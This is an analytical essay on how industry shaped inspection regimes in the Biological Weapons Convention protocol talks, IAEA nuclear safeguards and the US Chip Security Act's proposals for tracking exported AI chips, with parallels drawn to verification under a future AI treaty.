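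The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) called it a "gentleman's agreement" for that reason. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition, called a protocol, and instructed it to protect trade secrets and avoid harming industrial development. The group first met in Geneva in January 1995. By 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed phrases into a 218-page compromise text.

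### What the draft would have required

The drafts combined declarations, visits and investigations. Each year, governments would have reported their biodefence work (research on protecting people from biological weapons), vaccine plants, highest-containment laboratories, and some other sites that handled dangerous germs or ran large fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). Dando analysed the July 1998 draft in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, written for a group at Bradford University that strongly favoured the protocol. The declaration form consisted mostly of yes-or-no questions and broad size ranges, and the draft exempted makers of soap, food and drink. Government surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Worldwide estimates were around 2,500.

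Inspectors would have made random visits to check that declarations were accurate, and clarification visits when a declaration was ambiguous or incomplete. In the 1998 draft, a random visit would last at most 48 hours, with a team of no more than four or six people (the negotiators had not settled which). The inspectors could look around, interview staff and read records. They could have samples tested only if the company offered, and the company's own staff would run the tests. *Visits* (Pearson 1999) describes a later proposal for about 140 visits a year, two-thirds of them random. If those random visits had been spread equally across 2,500 sites, each site could have expected one about every 27 years.

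Investigations were for accusations of cheating. A team could go to a suspect plant, or into the field after an unusual outbreak of disease.

### What PhRMA accepted and opposed

In May 1996 PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the aims of the convention and said that a compliance protocol could reduce the threat of biological weapons. But its white paper, which Tucker summarises, would have allowed only challenge inspections, which are based on an alleged violation. Each inspection would have needed evidence amounting to probable cause and the votes of three-quarters of the future organisation's executive council. On a council of 40, 11 members could have stopped an inspection by withholding their votes. The inspected company would also have had the final say on which information was secret.

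Chemical companies had preferred routine inspections to challenge inspections, but PhRMA objected that routine visits were unlikely to detect or deter cheating, and that they would cost companies money, expose their secrets and possibly damage their reputations. According to Tucker, it favoured the strict voting rule for challenge inspections because the industry assumed that nobody would ever find probable cause at a legitimate drug plant. The rule let PhRMA support the most confrontational kind of inspection at little risk to its members. An AI developer could similarly endorse surprise inspections of suspected cheats while opposing the routine visits that would reach its own data centres.

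PhRMA had softened a little by August 2000, when members of its biological weapons committee wrote a joint article with the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), both groups supported annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They disagreed about visits to sites that had not been accused of a violation. The Federation considered these visits essential, while PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk to secrets and reputations.

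The two groups agreed that American law should let a plant's managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see. Companies would also approve declarations about their own sites and comment on people nominated as inspectors. Managers know best which details are secret, but if their plant were breaking the treaty, they would also have the most to hide. Draft wording published by the BWC Ad Hoc Group prohibited governments from using confidentiality to conceal evasion. A government without the power to overrule managers could hardly guarantee that confidentiality was not being used this way.

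The industry objected most strongly to clarification visits. The heads of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute jointly called them "low-threshold challenge inspections". Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the industry feared such a visit would bring the bad press of an accusation without the evidence to support one. PhRMA also thought a hostile government might request visits to harass companies or retaliate for an inspection of its own sites.

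Most European governments wanted random visits, as did Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, while the United States and Japan opposed them. In May 1998 Britain, then holding the European Union presidency, briefed European drug companies on the draft in Brussels. Later that month a biosafety specialist from Novartis spoke about the consequences for industrial operations at a European Federation of Biotechnology meeting in Vienna, according to the programme on the genetics website HUM-MOLGEN. European companies were discussing a plan that their governments already supported, whereas PhRMA was trying to change its government's position. This doesn't show that European companies wanted the visits, since companies also attend briefings on plans they dislike.

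### Why drug companies feared more for their secrets

PhRMA argued that its members had far more valuable secrets than makers of bulk chemicals, because drug development depends heavily on research. Tucker mentions that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were valued at more than $1 billion. A congressional bill of November 1999 warned that losing one bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions.

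A strain is valuable to a thief because it copies itself. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of slides by Douglas Brown of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. At that rate, one cell would become about a trillion cells, or one gram, in ten hours. In this respect, a stolen strain is more like the weights of an AI model than like a chemical recipe, although the thief would still need a factory to make the drug and regulators' approval to sell it.

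The draft protocol protected strains reasonably well, since inspectors could not take samples on their own initiative. The plant itself was harder to hide. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and its potential profit, and that even the ordinary arrangement of equipment can give a company an advantage (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). A drug company may also build its production line before it launches the product, and a rival who saw the fermenters at that stage could estimate how much the company expected to sell.

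Companies also feared for their reputations. A vaccine maker can lose customers over a rumour that it makes germ weapons, even if inspectors later clear it. According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, a paper on PhRMA's position, the association insisted on due process and a presumption of innocence.

The Bradford researchers replied that drug plants were already tightly regulated and that few would have to make declarations. Dando suggested that the industry had formed its objections before the draft limited the number of visits. But PhRMA still opposed the visits in 2000, when it knew the text better. Its members already admitted government inspectors to check manufacturing quality, but those inspectors do not work for an organisation whose members include the home governments of rival companies.

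### The trial visits

Several governments held practice visits during the talks. Britain and Brazil held one together in 1996, and a list of the Ad Hoc Group's working papers includes a Canadian report on a practice visit to a defence research establishment. Pearson cites the British and Brazilian trial mainly as evidence that a visiting team could stay on for a few days to give technical advice. That would benefit the host, but it is little help in judging the risk of leaks of confidential information.

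Brown's slides describe an American trial that tested the protection of secrets more directly. The government-owned site had to give the visitors access while protecting confidential business information. The visitors still picked up what the slides call "limited proprietary information". They also became more suspicious about areas the hosts had closed, even though the hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. The trial's organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to demonstrate that nobody was doing, had done or would do illicit work there.

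The small leak is less worrying for managed access than the visitors' suspicion. There is no claim in the slides that the leak would have helped a competitor, whereas the mock spy at Monsanto's chemical plant learned enough to save a competitor time and money. But a company that shields a room to protect a product may look guilty, so it has to choose between losing a secret and attracting further inquiry. AI developers would face the same choice if they withheld part of their code.

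A government-owned site was also a poor substitute for a commercial plant making a new drug. The 1999 bill had proposed a series of trials in industry during and after the negotiations. In 2004, three years after the talks failed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2004) was still working with American drug industry experts on plans for trial inspections, and chemical industry representatives described their own.

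### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Representatives of more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just endorsed it as the basis for an agreement. That count probably overstates their enthusiasm, since the Acronym Institute reported suspicions that some delegations had supported the text to score political points before an American refusal they already expected.

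Mahley mainly argued that inspections would not catch cheats. Inspectors of nuclear or chemical plants can count critical materials, but the operators of a biological facility can destroy their stock and regrow it from a few cells. The purpose of the work can also be ambiguous. A company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin first produces a large amount of the toxin and then inactivates it with formaldehyde, so for a time it has the same substance as a weapons maker. Tucker estimated that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks, but one proposed threshold for declaring a site that worked with dangerous germs was 100 litres.

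Supporters of the protocol had a good answer to part of this. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that a cheat's best option was to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant. Random visits would make this risky and push the cheat towards a secret site, where he would have to hide all activity, not just its purpose. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors had found records showing that the country had imported 17 tons of food for growing bacteria, which the government could not explain. The inspectors had much greater powers over a defeated country than any treaty would give, but their success shows that inspectors can learn a lot without finding a weapon.

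The United States seemed to claim that visits could harm a company without revealing enough to catch a violator. Both can be true, because a visitor can see the size and arrangement of a production line without finding out what the company grew there last month.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, raised the more damaging objection that Washington had not compared the draft with the existing convention, which allowed no inspections. They also recalled that the United States had proposed in 1994 that a future regime should cover commercial sites, and in 1998 had signed a joint paper supporting visits.

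Protecting biodefence secrets was probably at least as important to the government as protecting companies' secrets. Mahley said that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore the most national security information at risk. Negotiators had already agreed to an American request to cut the number of biodefence and production sites that governments would declare, but he still considered the protection insufficient. He also complained that some governments wanted to abolish export controls on germs and equipment in return for accepting the protocol.

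PhRMA seems to have influenced the American position without controlling it. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted limited inspections to protect military as well as commercial secrets, and PhRMA supported them against the National Security Council's staff, who wanted to go further. In September 1997 PhRMA's representatives urged the council's staff to settle on a policy that would protect the industry. The agencies stayed deadlocked until the following January, when a crisis over weapons inspections in Iraq forced a compromise. The new policy ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wished, but it included clarification visits and let a simple majority approve a challenge inspection. The White House had not consulted PhRMA on the policy.

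The 2001 rejection also went further than PhRMA had publicly asked. PhRMA had accepted declarations and challenge investigations, but the new administration refused any version of the text. Its review had found 37 serious problems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Industry's objections therefore probably reinforced a decision that the government had its own reasons to make. They might have mattered more in the Senate if the protocol had got there. The chemical industry's endorsement had been crucial when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Tucker warned a year later that PhRMA's hostility could lead the Senate to reject the protocol.

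Tucker blamed much of that hostility on the White House, which had largely excluded the drug industry from the negotiations. American officials had brought chemical manufacturers into their talks in 1978, and the companies later defended the rules they had helped write. But PhRMA had rejected routine visits in 1996, two years before the White House left it out of the 1998 compromise, and its members would have had valuable strains and unlaunched products to protect even if officials had consulted them. Earlier consultation might have produced better safeguards and made the association less hostile, but it might still have rejected random visits.

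Drug companies also had little to lose if the talks failed, because they faced nothing like the chemical treaty's limits on trade with non-members. India proposed similar rules for biology, with free trade in germs and equipment among members and restrictions only on outsiders, but Western governments resisted because they wanted to keep their own export controls. The protocol was also unfinished, unlike the chemical treaty in 1997, so American refusal could stop it. NTI reports that the chairman saw no sense in continuing without the United States and its large biotechnology industry.

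The United States promised in 2001 to develop other ways of strengthening the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe two decades of stalemate, with no serious study of the alternatives, until an American statement at the convention's 2022 review conference reopened the discussion.

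## The nuclear industry and the design of international safeguards

Inspections for biological weapons never began, but nuclear companies have had international inspectors in their plants since the 1960s. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which several proposals for an AI agency use as a model. They check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, and the IAEA calls these checks safeguards. Governments first narrowed the inspections, largely to protect industry, and later widened them.

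At first the IAEA inspected only particular plants, usually because the country that had sold the reactor or its fuel insisted on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material, but it placed no such duty on the five countries that had the weapons.

### The objections from West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan were building large civil nuclear industries. Under the treaty their companies would have to admit inspectors, while American, British and Soviet competitors would not. A report by the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, published by the National Security Archive, lists Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industry, among the West German critics who thought the treaty would hold back peaceful nuclear work and deprive the country of the technical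 spin-offs of developing weapons. Some critics also feared that inspectors from Communist countries would spy on Western plants, and that the Soviet Union would use the treaty to hamper West German industry.

American officials took the discontent seriously. In April 1967 Hughes sent the acting secretary of state *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (Hughes, 1967). West Germany had a strong bargaining position because the treaty would have been much less valuable without it. David Fischer, an IAEA official for more than 20 years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the Soviet Union had come to support safeguards mainly out of concern about the West German nuclear programme. Moscow disliked West German ideas for limiting inspections but accepted them once Bonn had convinced it that West Germany would not join otherwise.

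West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 but announced that it would postpone ratification, in a statement reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). It first wanted an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European body that already inspected its members' nuclear plants. It did not ratify until May 1975, and Japan followed a year later. The United States and Britain tried to remove the commercial grievance by offering to put their own civil plants under safeguards, but the Soviet Union made no such offer until 1982.

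There is much more evidence about the governments that spoke for their industries than about the companies themselves. Berg's role suggests that business leaders shared the worry, but it doesn't show that they wrote the demands.

### Bookkeeping in place of inspectors

Scientists at the Nuclear Research Centre in Karlsruhe, led by Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz, devised an inspection method to address the objections. The "Karlsruhe Doctrine" of May 1968 proposed that inspectors should measure the nuclear material flowing through a plant and largely leave the plant itself alone.

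The operator divides the plant into areas and records everything that crosses the boundary of each one. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 190. It should hold 510 kilograms, and if a stock-taking finds 508, the operator has to explain the missing two. The measuring takes place at "strategic points", such as where material enters and leaves, and instruments can do much of it. Fewer inspectors need to come, and they have less reason to walk past a process the company wants to hide.

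Material accounting was more than a pretext for keeping inspectors out, because it could follow material through a country's entire nuclear industry, whereas the older safeguards covered single plants or shipments. But it depended on accurate measurement. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors tested the accounting at a plant in West Valley, New York, that was reprocessing ten tons of used reactor fuel. Less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for, but that could still be about 30 kilograms. The fuel was low-enriched uranium, which is too weak for a bomb. With the same error on ten tons of highly enriched uranium, the missing amount could exceed the 25 kilograms that the IAEA's advisers later thought a beginner would need for a first weapon. Accounting for AI compute would have the same difficulty if a small percentage of chip-hours went unexplained.

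*The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) criticises governments for adopting the method before anyone had proved that it worked. The United States backed it over the IAEA's protests and told a former IAEA official that the agency's purpose was to serve its members, not itself. Jiri Beranek, a long-serving Czech adviser to the IAEA, told Ozga in 1998 that strategic points had made safeguards more expensive and more complicated.

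### What the model agreement conceded

From June 1970 to March 1971 a committee in Vienna, in which 48 countries took part, wrote a model for the agreements that each country would sign with the IAEA. It is still known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Ozga considers the protection of industry the main motive for limiting inspections. The committee granted some of the limits and refused others:

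| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Confine inspectors to strategic points (Euratom countries) | Accepted for routine inspections |
| Apply safeguards to nuclear material only, not to plants and equipment (Euratom countries) | Accepted |
| Exempt uranium ore and concentrate (uranium exporters) | Exempt from inspection, but countries must report their trade in it |
| Let the IAEA check only how a country runs its own controls (Japan) | Refused; the IAEA may take its own measurements |
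| Let inspectors observe national instruments and seals but not install their own (Japan) | Refused |
| Abolish unannounced inspections (Japan) | Refused |
| Leave blueprints out of the design information that countries provide (Italy) | Refused |

The restriction to strategic points was probably the most important concession. Under the older rules, inspectors could go anywhere in a plant under safeguards. Now a routine visit took them only to places agreed in advance, though these had to include every place the IAEA needed for its task. The IAEA could also ask for a "special inspection", with no set limit on access, and if the government refused, the agency's board could order it to let the inspectors in.

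The model agreement, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The same words were already in the older rules, collected in IAEA (2026), so the objectors had not won this promise. The committee added that the IAEA must ask for no more information than it needs and must avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development. A government may also keep sensitive design information at home and have inspectors examine it there, much as the Alcolac chemical plant later kept its drawings in a locked container. Hungary warned that too much stress on minimising checks would make them less effective.

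The Euratom countries still wanted more, and instructed their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the treaty's safeguards itself while the IAEA made only spot checks. The IAEA refused. Under the 1973 agreement both organisations inspect, and Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant. Japan obtained nearly the same terms on condition that it build a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators defended these arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer calls that defence "a convenient fiction", since the arrangements were meant to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty.

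### Surprise visits to the centrifuge halls

Ten years later, some of the same countries agreed to admit inspectors to the rooms they most wanted to keep closed. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Gas centrifuges, which operators connect in large numbers into cascades, do this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The same kind of machine can make both the slightly enriched uranium that power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need.

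Inspectors who stay outside the cascade hall can weigh and sample the declared uranium that goes in and comes out. But they cannot easily tell whether the operator is also feeding in undeclared uranium or has rearranged the pipes to make material for a bomb. To check, they need to enter the hall, where they might learn how the centrifuges are built. That knowledge is valuable to competitors and to governments that want a bomb, so there were good security and commercial reasons to keep inspectors out.

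Disagreement over entry to such areas had held up a standard approach for more than a decade by November 1980, when six countries with the technology started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. The six were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three were partners in a joint enrichment venture but struggled to agree on a common position. Using documents that the governments later released, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo without them.

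In February 1983 the project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". IAEA inspectors may enter the cascade halls without warning a limited number of times, and they do their other checks outside. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that the participants judged this the best way to combine credible checks with protection of secrets and a small burden on operators. An operator who had rearranged the pipes could not count on putting them back before an unannounced visit. The limit on visits also gives inspectors little time to study the machines.

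The participants also concluded that the approach should apply equally to all holders of the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The United States and Britain, which as nuclear powers had no treaty duty to accept inspection, also committed to it. This addressed the old West German complaint about exempt competitors more directly than any secrecy clause could. An AI developer worried about its rivals would presumably want them to accept the same inspections before it opened a data centre to surprise visits.

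Governments and inspectorates negotiated the deal, although much of what they were protecting belonged to plant operators. They succeeded partly because the project dealt only with declared commercial plants, which let them set aside a larger disagreement. West Germany and Japan differed with the United States over whether safeguards should deal with undeclared material at all. Putting the deal into practice still took time, and a participant recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that he was still negotiating over it in 1985.

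### What Iraq revealed

In June 1984 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency had found no sign that anyone had diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material in 1983. In two cases the agency could draw no conclusion for part of the year (Tempus, *Progress in safeguards*). Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had apparently been running a secret weapons programme since 1981.

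Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons effort in 1991, after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. They found three clandestine uranium enrichment programmes and work on a bomb design. By French and other estimates, the effort involved many thousands of people and would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion. Weapons designers from four nuclear powers studied the captured documents in 1992 and reportedly thought Iraq had been at least three years away from a crude weapon.

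Iraq's programme used none of the material that the country had declared, so the IAEA's accounts could be correct without revealing it. Limiting inspectors to strategic points was not the main reason they missed it. At the Tuwaitha research centre, the reactors they visited were at one end of the site, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest. Fischer doubts that more curious inspectors would have learned much more. Inspectors would also have missed the programme under the older rules, which let them move freely inside a plant but covered only listed plants.

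Two other gaps had more to do with industry's interests. Because INFCIRC/153 applied safeguards to nuclear material, a government did not have to report a plant until it contained some, and exporters of nuclear equipment did not have to report their sales. Governments had resisted procedures that might delay international trade. Before the war, there were reports that Iraq had obtained centrifuge components from abroad, chiefly from Germany. If suppliers had been required to report such sales, the IAEA might have had an early warning, although a company determined to break the rules could have not reported them.

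It was mainly governments that chose not to look for hidden plants. In 1968 the safeguards expert Mason Willrich thought full verification would be so intrusive that many countries might reject the treaty. Italy's delegate to the 1970 committee could not imagine the IAEA dealing with material that a country had not declared. Another delegate objected that if the IAEA checked information from every source, a hostile country could supply false reports about a neighbour. American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search, because Washington would provide information when necessary. Before the Gulf War the IAEA never used a special inspection to look at an undeclared site.

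The IAEA also made a mistake of its own, which had nothing to do with protecting trade secrets. It visited Iraq's declared reactors only twice a year because it counted the highly enriched fuel in each one separately. The reactors together held enough of this fuel for a bomb, and the IAEA's rules would have permitted more visits if it had counted the total. During the war, Iraq planned to seize the fuel just after an inspection and make a single weapon from it, though Fischer thinks the plan was implausible.

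Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the board in July 1991 that to find hidden plants, inspectors needed intelligence about where to look, the right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. He could cite the IAEA's existing power to conduct special inspections, but lawyers still dispute whether agreements on the 1971 model, by themselves, let the agency investigate undeclared material. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), written by a participant in that dispute, argues that the other side relies too heavily on what the United States thought during the negotiations.

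The board approved a remedy, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Countries that accept it must report more, including their trade in specified nuclear equipment, and give inspectors wider access. Germany had shaped the 1971 rules but was largely isolated in the talks on the new ones. Companies still kept much of their earlier protection. The UK's version of the protocol (UK Government, 2018) requires the IAEA to guard "commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its checks to the minimum consistent with its purpose.

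## Nvidia and the tracking of exported AI chips

Chinese companies need an American licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, but a chip legally exported to Malaysia or Singapore can be sent on to China, and American officials have few ways of noticing. Members of Congress have been trying since May 2025 to require location verification for exported chips. Nvidia declined to support them for about 18 months, then announced on 30 November 2026 that some of its foreign customers would have to accept tracking.

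An AI treaty would need the same check. The American dispute is about smuggling, but it shows how a chipmaker behaves when a government wants to know where its chips are.

### How chips reach China

Most smuggled chips are first sold legally. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

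Nobody knows the total value of Nvidia chips diverted to China. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth had reached the country in three months, while C4ADS, a nonprofit investigator, traced only $13.4 million worth along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating how much of that hardware, if any, went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

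Nvidia's account of chip diversion has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 the company said diversion was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 1 December Huang testified under oath to House committees behind closed doors. He accepted that some chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, who is cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

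### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced a House version, for which U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven co-sponsors from both parties. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

The bill would make the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced data-centre chips. An amendment Huizenga offered in June 2026 names three such mechanisms and lets the department approve others (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

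Site inspectors periodically visit the buyer's data centre and count the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but fairly objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, and a dishonest operator can prepare for a visit it expects. The governments that negotiated access to centrifuge halls insisted on unannounced inspections for this reason. Even with notice, a buyer that had already sold its chips would have to borrow replacements for the visit, which is difficult if the inspector checks serial numbers.

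Company attestations are cheaper. A US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries, or another firm the department considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for every chip. An American company has to show that it keeps secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. This would suit a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad, but the value of an attestation depends on the company's honesty.

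The third method, ping signals, is the timed exchange of messages that Scher and Thiergart describe. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), MIT Technology Review considers pings the hardest of the three methods to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

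The requirement became looser as the bill moved through Congress. The original Senate text, as published by the U.S. Congress, defined a security mechanism without listing any options, and Transformer reported a 180-day deadline. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August allowed a year.

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
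| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | A software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Site audits, pings or another approved mechanism, as far as practicable |
| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | Site audits, attestations, pings or another approved mechanism, as far as the Commerce Department itself recommends |

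Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, since the chipmakers' association was asking for a slower process, but sponsors also loosen bills to win votes, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this one 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The June amendment contains several other protections for chipmakers. The department may waive the requirement if, among other conditions, it finds an undue burden on American competitiveness. The amendment does not oblige the department to demand physical changes to the hardware, and companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs have no duties under it. It also offers an incentive by requiring the department to tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls. Baker and colleagues proposed much the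 same bargain for verified chips, but the amendment would only require the department to consider it.

### How far away a chip can be

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after a server sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 300,000 × 0.005 = 1,500 kilometres. That includes the trip there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server.

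Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server timing their replies is in neighbouring Singapore. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. A 20-millisecond reply is inconclusive and gives the verifier reason to test again, because the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which includes Shenzhen, or still in Johor on a congested network. Chips are usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, because signals take indirect routes through optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly than in a vacuum.

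The method needs servers close to the chips, especially near a border. If a chip's reply reached a server in Hanoi in 5 milliseconds, the chip could still be in the Chinese city of Nanning, about 320 kilometres away. The reply would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to rule that out.

A smuggler cannot fool the test by placing a relay computer near the server, because only the chip can sign the reply, so the message still has to travel to the chip and back. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, as Scher and Thiergart warned. Satellite navigation would be simpler than pings, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

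IAPS estimated that the firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software) might cost less than $1 million to roll out. The pings would also take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026 from selling less advanced chips to China alone, so the direct cost of pings can hardly explain its reluctance.

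### What tracking cannot do

Tracking does not let anyone switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the verifier learns only that it has stopped reporting. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That would at least start an inquiry, but by then the chips may be running in a building that American officials cannot enter.

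Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any of them, a practice Washington has begun to restrict through separate rules. Treaty inspectors would therefore still need compute accounting.

The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a treaty with the same limit would give the United States the kind of exemption that West Germany and Japan resented in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

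### The "no backdoors" statement

In the summer of 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20, a chip it was selling in China. Transformer reported that the tracking bill appeared to have fuelled Chinese concerns. Nvidia responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain hidden controls and argues that they never should.

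The argument has a good precedent in the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave officials a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users distrusted it because officials had access. Nvidia concludes that any hidden control becomes a target for hackers, and it compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

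The statement hardly bears on location verification, however, because a ping needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia itself distinguishes built-in hardware controls from optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and such software can report where a chip is. The June amendment makes a similar distinction. It provides that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban, because the department could conceivably impose a kill switch under another legal power.

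The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a more relevant security objection. Companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who broke the tracking mechanism might learn the location of chips in military and government systems. That risk is real but depends on the design. A tracking feature in every chip might put American military sites at risk, while software that only foreign customers install would not.

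The center also pointed out that the original Senate bill ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has since said that he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Nvidia's warning therefore makes more sense as an objection to what might follow the bill than to the bill itself. Some treaty designers want a way to switch chips off, so the company would probably raise the same objection in treaty talks, with more justification.

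### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and most other large American chip companies, took a different position. In July 2025 it and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a thorough review of their technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

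Nvidia had already introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, software that customers install on their servers to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. An open-source program reads data from each chip and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, the software also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

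The association's claim can be defended if read narrowly. Locating chips is much easier when the customer installs the software and wants it to work than when the owner is trying to deceive you. Nobody had run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips against determined smugglers, so "untested" was fair. "Potentially infeasible" was harder to justify, because researchers had demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours AI regulation, also cited Nvidia's own documents as evidence that the processors already contained the necessary key.

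Foster then claimed that Nvidia privately agreed with him. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted during technical discussions along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not reply to the magazine's questions. Foster is the only source for this claim, he has a bill to promote, and he said that the representatives never put anything in writing. He also did not ask them why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily.

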